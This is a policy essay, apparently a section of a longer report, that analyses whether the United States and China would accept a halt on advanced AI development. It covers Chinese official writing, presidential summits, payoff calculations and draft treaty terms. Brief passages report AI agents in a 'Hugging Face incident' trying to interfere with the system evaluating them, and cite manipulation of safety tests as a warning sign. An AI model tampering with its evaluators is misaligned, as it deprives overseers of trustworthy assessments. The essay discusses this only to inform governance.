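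None of this led Zhong to propose a halt. The essay blames American policy for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and insists that refusing to develop AI is not the answer. *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, used the American accident in a similar way, and also to promote Chinese AI. Meng (2026), in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, wrote that safety and development were never an either-or choice, and pointed out that the safeguards on several closed models had stopped them from helping to analyse the attack. Hugging Face's engineers had finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model.

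When American executives asked for a slowdown in September, Beijing dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering". That week the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that didn't mention human extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). His greatest concern was that deepfakes and influence campaigns could ruin social stability, and his next was cyberattacks that harvest sensitive data. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that he also saw an immediate risk to the party's hold on power.

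Beijing did not refuse to talk. Shortly before, the state broadcaster CCTV had published a post that many observers read as a list of conditions. The two sides would have to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States would have to show, with outside audits, that its rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict anything. The post singled out Anthropic for criticism. The conditions suggest that Beijing expects American safety proposals to also be attempts to hold China back, the same suspicion that made an American offer look like a trap in the earlier example.

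Then, on 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* itself published a much stronger warning. According to jacquesthibs, the article described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might form goals that people never intended and endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk ever to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The article doesn't call for anyone to slow down. Some Chinese readers also understand its term for the explosion, 智能爆发, more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

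The *Qiushi* article matters for a halt because it starts from the same forecast as believers in a decisive strategic advantage but reaches a different conclusion. The danger it describes is loss of control, not American dominance, and loss of control would hurt China whoever caused it.

That kind of fear could do more to support a halt than fear of dominance. The earlier calculation included a Chinese government that thinks a close second does nearly as well as the winner (w = 0.2) and gives the United States an 80% chance of winning. If that government puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, it values racing at −0.17 and a freeze at −0.30, so it refuses the freeze. If it puts the risk at 10%, the value of racing falls to −0.61 and it accepts. It also has little reason to cheat, because secretly breaking the freeze would be worth −0.32 even if victory were certain, slightly worse than keeping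 it. A government that feared American dominance but put the risk at 1% would accept the same freeze, but it would gain 1.24 by successfully breaking it.

### What Chinese laboratories and scholars expect

People who build AI in China talk about self-improvement much more freely than officials do. Tang Jie, who co-founded Z.ai, considers it a critical route to AI as capable as people but also warns that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai hopes its next model will train itself entirely, and the top AI scientist at Tencent, another Chinese technology company, regards recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea".

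In 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" (*China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*). A year later, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report that sets out five stages toward AI that improves without human help (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) presents the Chinese research on self-improvement as an effort to close the gap with the United States.

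Alibaba's share price rose after it presented the roadmap, which is a reason for some skepticism about company announcements. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match people but not to far surpass them. If so, they might work hard on self-improvement without expecting it to give anyone lasting dominance.

Scholars are more divided, and several worry openly. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, who founded the university's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), have helped to organise international meetings on AI safety since 2023. At the April 2026 meeting in London, they and Western scientists signed a statement warning that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). Governments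 can share this fear without agreeing about superintelligence, because it concerns weak attackers whose success would benefit neither China nor the United States.

Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, was blunter at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026. He said that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them to extinction had always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). In January, *People's Daily* had already carried Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), on why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. State media also reported American warnings in September. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates a *Global Times* report on Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Chinese officials may reject such fears, but they are almost certainly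 aware of them.

### Do China's leaders expect superintelligence?

Many Western analysts have long thought that China's leaders do not believe AI will give one state a decisive strategic advantage. They think Beijing sees AI as a powerful industrial technology, wants to spread it throughout the economy, and is content to follow close behind the Americans at the frontier. If they are right, Beijing has little fear of being permanently dominated, and so has less reason to want a halt.

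There is good evidence for part of this. In June 2026 the party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister publication of *Qiushi*, ran three experts' essays under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), meaning "the stronger AI gets, the more we need what". One of the three, Yang Jianlei, argues that AI is a new tool of production that extends human labour and intelligence, not a mysterious form of digital life or an all-powerful black box. He sees the global contest moving from ever-larger models to practical use, where China has plentiful electricity, a complete range of industries and millions of factories for trying things out. Wen (2026), a July commentary in *Qiushi* titled *让技术永远成为人的工具*, likewise argues that technology must always remain a human tool.

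The Council on Foreign Relations finds similar thinking among Chinese technologists and officials, many of whom doubt that large language models are the best path to advanced AI. It suspects this argument may be self-serving, since China has fewer of the chips that large models need.

But the same *Hongqi Wengao* essay contradicts the idea that China likes being a fast follower. Yang counts "follower-style innovation" among the country's deeper weaknesses. He writes that Chinese engineers are good at improving what others have opened up, but the main theories and breakthroughs have come from the West, so each new generation of technology puts China back in the awkward position of catching up. He calls moving from following to leading a key problem China must now solve. Writing in *Qiushi* as head of a state research academy, Yu (2026) also treats faster AI development as a strategic question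 for the country in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*.

These writers do fear the United States, but they fear depending on it, which is not what a belief in a decisive strategic advantage would predict. Yang worries that foreigners control China's supply of advanced training chips and most of the leading software for building AI. A government with this fear wants its own chips and software, and a halt that froze its chip industry would make the fear worse.

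Chinese leaders are more alarmed about loss of control than is usually assumed. Xi has called for AI to remain "always under human control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same dangers before Anthropic's researchers raised them in September. The Center for American Progress suspects that the party is more afraid of a reckless American laboratory than of its own companies, which it believes it can manage. That is a guess, but it fits Zhong's essay, which treats American policy as making loss of control more likely.

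The evidence up to the summer of 2026 supports the view that China's leaders were not planning around superintelligence, but it does not support the view that they were happy to come second. The November article in *Qiushi* makes it less certain that they were not planning around superintelligence, because it shows that someone with access to the party's most authoritative journal wants its readers, who include most senior officials, to think about an intelligence explosion.

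That may not make Beijing want a halt. China has never publicly asked for one, and the earlier calculation offers three possible explanations. Its leaders may not expect the winner to dominate, may expect to catch up, or may doubt that the United States would honour a deal. The emphasis on factories suggests that they expect winning to bring only a modest advantage, the laboratories' work on self-improvement suggests that they hope to catch up, and the CCTV conditions suggest distrust. Each view is probably held by some people in Beijing.

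### What the two presidents agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. None produced a limit on how fast either country may develop it.

Their summit in May led to plans for official talks on AI, with Bessent heading the American side. Before the talks, American officials were thinking mainly about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. They also suggested that companies in both countries police themselves and share information about AI-driven cyberattacks.

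In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments only partly agreed on the name. The White House said both leaders would use "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said more cautiously that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of term (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). The day news of the dialogue came out, Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" the two countries' efforts.

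Trump sounded different eight weeks later. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs, who compared the two governments' accounts, found that the Chinese record of the meeting was short and added little detail.

A promise to keep people involved in military decisions constrains neither side much, because a country can keep it and still race to superintelligence. "Joint guardrails" could mean almost anything. The change is still notable because Trump had ruled out slowing AI development in September and had treated the whole subject as a hoax. If he now takes the danger more seriously, the calculation implies that he should become more open to a halt, even if he wants to win just as much. He may also have just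 wanted something pleasant to announce at the end of a summit.

### What public statements cannot show

In public, each government addresses the other as well as its own citizens, investors and allies. When Bessent says that China won't pause, he may believe it, or he may be giving a more respectable reason than wanting to win. An official who privately expected lasting American dominance would have good reason not to say so, since Chinese leaders might respond by trying harder to catch up or to interfere.

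Arms control history gives some idea of how far a government's stated aims can differ from its real ones. In 1970 the White House offered to ban multiple warheads and meant the offer to fail. Historians know this only because the US government later declassified its records. Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments has such records for AI, and China may never release its own.

Chinese statements are also hard to interpret. Wen is certainly a pen name, and Zhong may be one too. An essay on *Qiushi*'s website carries less authority than an article in the printed journal, which carries less than a speech by Xi. Chinese writers also use "loss of control" in many ways, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. One may mean a machine that escapes its makers' control, and another may mean rumours that spread faster than censors can delete them. Washington and Beijing could therefore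 agree to prevent loss of control without realising that they had promised different things.

Governments' actions are better evidence, especially actions that would make little sense without the belief. If Washington thought that a small lead would decide everything, it would probably stop selling advanced chips to China altogether and secure its companies' laboratories against foreign spies, however much that slowed their work. If Beijing thought so, it would probably gather its scarce chips into one project and stop its companies from giving away their best models. Yet Moonshot let anyone download the weights of Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the time. A trailing state might allow this while it has little to lose by sharing, so how Beijing responded if a Chinese model caught up would be stronger evidence. Some experts already read Xi's July remarks about security as a hint that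 Beijing might then restrict open models.

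## Which terms of a halt would change each side's answer?

A state that refuses one halt may accept another on different terms. But a term that persuades Washington often disadvantages Beijing, and vice versa. Every term also depends on verification, because neither government would make concessions in return for promises it could not check.

The simple calculation shows how much room there is for a bargain. Suppose the winner of the race would dominate (w = 1) and American officials think they have an 80% chance of winning. The terms of a halt can favour the United States by some amount that China loses, where 0 is an equal halt and 1 would be as good for the United States as winning.

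| Chance of catastrophe | Least the United States would accept | Most China would concede if it agrees about the odds | Most China would concede if it expects an even race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 8% | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

If the two governments agree about the odds, some terms of a halt are acceptable to both at any level of risk, because a halt spares each of them the danger. But if China expects an even race, no terms are acceptable to both until the risk reaches about 5.7%.

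### Keeping the gap or closing it

Freezing the gap would make the United States more willing to halt. In the earlier freeze calculation, China loses 0.3 from a freeze. If the United States gains the same amount, it accepts a freeze once the risk passes 5.4%, compared with 10.7% for an equal halt. But because China loses from the freeze, a Chinese government that expects an even race refuses it at any risk below 6%.

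Letting China catch up before a halt would remove China's main objection, but the United States would lose the lead it most wants to keep. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written shortly before the May 2026 summit, uses the Soviet example to argue that serious talks on controlling AI will be impossible until Beijing has comparable abilities. It advises the United States to keep a restrained lead and seek smaller agreements in the meantime.

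A halt between equals is also fragile if a small lead is decisive. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an agreement between equals holds only if a cheat would need a lead of at least about seven months to win. Someone who thinks two or three months would be enough should expect such a halt to collapse.

A state can also accept unequal terms in return for something else, as Japan did in 1922 when it agreed to a smaller fleet and got a ban on new American bases nearby.

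### A draft treaty between unequal powers

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if built soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary.

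Under the draft, the United States and China would begin as the only members of the governing council, which acts by consensus, so each would have a veto. This suits China, which gets an equal say despite having weaker AI. But inspecting a suspected secret site also requires consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared data centres, as well as its own spies. The draft also lets a member sabotage a forbidden project, or bomb it as a last resort.

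The draft bans training any new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs above 10^22 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The draft also bans research into better training methods, which have been cutting the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Without that ban, a run at the limit two years from now could match one that takes nine times as much computing today.

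People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep working on specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked them.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In some respects, though, it resembles a freeze, because it would stop the United States from extending that lead but do little to help China catch up. American companies would keep their best models, and China could not train models as good under the limit. The draft also bans research into better AI chips and requires both council members to approve sales of chipmaking machines, so Washington could block China's purchases.

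China would benefit in another way. The draft would stop the race to build better models, which JPMorganChase sees America betting on, but would let China keep spreading cheap AI.

Part of the draft is now out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer, though they acknowledge that a model able to automate AI research would need controls on its use as well as its training. Companies now use AI models to help build newer ones, so allowing the best models to stay in use might give the United States better tools for a secret programme.

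The draft offers a state that is behind the right to own large numbers of AI chips and use them under supervision, which countries that don't join would not have. This offer is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Countries would also pool resources in an early stage so that they could benefit from AI without paying for their own programmes. This would be worth much more to a country without AI companies than to China.

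### Sharing the benefits

If the winner had to share what it gained, winning would matter less to both countries. Suppose a sharing arrangement that would outlast the race reduced w from 1 to 0.5. The United States would then accept an equal halt at any risk above 5.7%, instead of 10.7%. Neither side would gain by cheating at any risk above 9.1%, instead of 16.7%. The leader would give up more under this arrangement, because it is more likely to win.

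Sharing can also make an unequal freeze harder to accept. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, China accepts the freeze when w is 0.5 but refuses it when w is 0.4, because losing the race is then more bearable than permanent second place.

These figures assume that the winner keeps its promise, but Gorbachev did not believe Reagan would keep his promise to share missile defence. A promise to share during a halt is easier to believe, because China could leave the halt if the benefits stopped. *Before parity* suggests a modest exchange of this kind. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers would test the software of selected Chinese firms using Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. This would make the firms' software safer without giving China the model.

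A joint project to build advanced AI would go further, since neither country would win alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an international monopoly on advanced AI would face some of the obstacles that have long hindered plans for international control of atomic energy. Scher and colleagues consider a globally monitored project only for the end of their proposed halt, as one possible condition for lifting it.

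### Guarantees against a sudden restart

China has reason to fear a halt that the United States could end overnight, because the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China by Kahl's estimate. Restrictions on leaving the halt would reduce this commitment problem.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must give 12 months' notice before it leaves. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The council can also limit how many chips factories make, so that nobody stockpiles them for a quick restart. Optionally, the two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

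These guarantees protect both countries but burden the leader more. The United States would put more computing power at risk and give up a sudden sprint, the option a believer in decisive strategic advantage values most.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that members give only four months' notice before withdrawing. Finke's main worry is that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to compete. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so members need to be able to leave within that time to stay ahead. But a short notice period also favours the United States. If China were six months behind, it could not catch up in four months, even if it started racing the day the notice arrived. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, it would need 12 months.

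The leader's answer also depends on how the halt would end. Finke proposes a halt for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the limit. The United States would give up less than under a permanent ban, but China would have to accept that the Americans might still be ahead when the race resumed.

### Slowing down and agreeing when to brake

A slowdown would delay the leader's pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage without ending it. Amodei's plan relies on this, but the plan is attractive to Washington only if China slows down too. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, even a slowdown that preserves the leader's gap leaves less time to respond to a later breakout.

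The study tests its results against Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the study's example, verified safety research by both countries extends cooperation from about 19 months to about 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. Both fall well short of the plan's five-year pause, though the example's numbers are illustrative.

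Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or a sharp rise in dangerous biological or cyber abilities. If these appeared faster than safeguards improved, both countries would slow or pause specified work.

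A halt that begins only when warning signs appear requires less of each side at the start than Scher and colleagues' treaty. Until then, the United States keeps its lead and China can still try to catch up. Agreeing on what counts as a warning sign is harder. According to Wagman, AI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, so a strict rule might require both countries to halt immediately.

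Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that a pact to halt AI development needs no trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and the consequences for the cheater are severe enough. The Center for American Progress likewise thinks that mutual self-interest is enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues instead that the major powers need at least enough trust to agree on inspections. It suggests they could build that trust by exchanging information about where large data centres are and what unreleased models can do.

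The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In the earlier example, a China that expected to lose an open race would keep to a freeze if inspectors had at least a 78% chance of catching it cheating in time. The United States would not need to trust China, but it would need great confidence in the inspectors, and both governments would have to let them in. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thinks narrow cooperation on the worst dangers is more likely than a sweeping slowdown.

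### Using a threat to get a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries. The United States could threaten to cut off advanced chips or restrict ordinary trade, for example.

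Whatever its form, the threat works by making refusal worse for China. In the freeze calculation, a Chinese government that thought a close second did nearly as well as the winner preferred racing to a freeze by 0.13, so it should accept the freeze if restrictions would reduce its payoff from refusing by more than that. A government that expected the winner to dominate, and gave itself slightly better than even odds of winning, preferred racing by 0.35. The threat is therefore weakest against a Chinese government that thinks it is about to catch up.

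Imposing restrictions may confirm China's fear that the United States seeks dominance, since a country with that aim would impose them too. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the Biden administration's chip controls as an attempt to create as wide a lead as possible. Chinese officials may already distrust the comparison with Cold War arms control. When Mark Beall mentioned American and Soviet nuclear cooperation in Beijing, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

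The threat might persuade China to sign. If it convinced the government in the first example that the winner would dominate, that government would accept the freeze even without any restrictions. But it would also gain nearly three times as much by cheating successfully, so the agreement could be harder to enforce.

The United States could limit the damage by promising to lift the restrictions as soon as China complied, and by putting the same limits on its own companies. A government that only wanted dominance would be unwilling to do either. Threatening to restrict ordinary trade instead of AI chips would also help, since cutting off chips would make Washington less willing to halt.

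China can retaliate as well. Rhodium reads the American decision to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that Chinese pressure, including control over critical raw materials, works. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes a later loosening of chip controls to fear of trade disruption, and adds that China doesn't want the chips. The Carnegie Endowment considers a gentler approach in which the United States would sell limited numbers of H200 chips and use each shipment as leverage.

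Either approach requires Washington to treat its restrictions as negotiable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a debate, centered on recursive self-improvement, about whether to bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them strictly. An administration that thinks self-improvement will bring dominance will probably want strict enforcement, which would leave it little to offer China in return for a halt.

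### A leader that expects to win safely

Most of these terms would not change the United States' answer if it is certain that it will win and dominate, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Racing is then worth 0.94 to it, compared with 0 for an equal halt and 0.3 for a freeze. Even if benefit sharing halved the winner's advantage, racing would be worth about 0.45. Guarantees against a restart make a halt less attractive to this leader, because they would stop it from resuming development if it changed its mind.

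A slowdown could appeal slightly to the United States. If extra safety work cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the race would be worth 0.97 to the United States, provided its victory stayed certain. The slowdown would stop being worthwhile if the American chance of winning fell below about 98.5%. China would have little reason to agree, since it would still lose.

Wagman's pact looks easier for this leader to sign, because someone who thinks AI is safe expects few warning signs. But one of those signs is AI rapidly taking over AI research, which is how a believer in decisive strategic advantage expects to win, so the leader would be promising to halt just as its lead began to grow.
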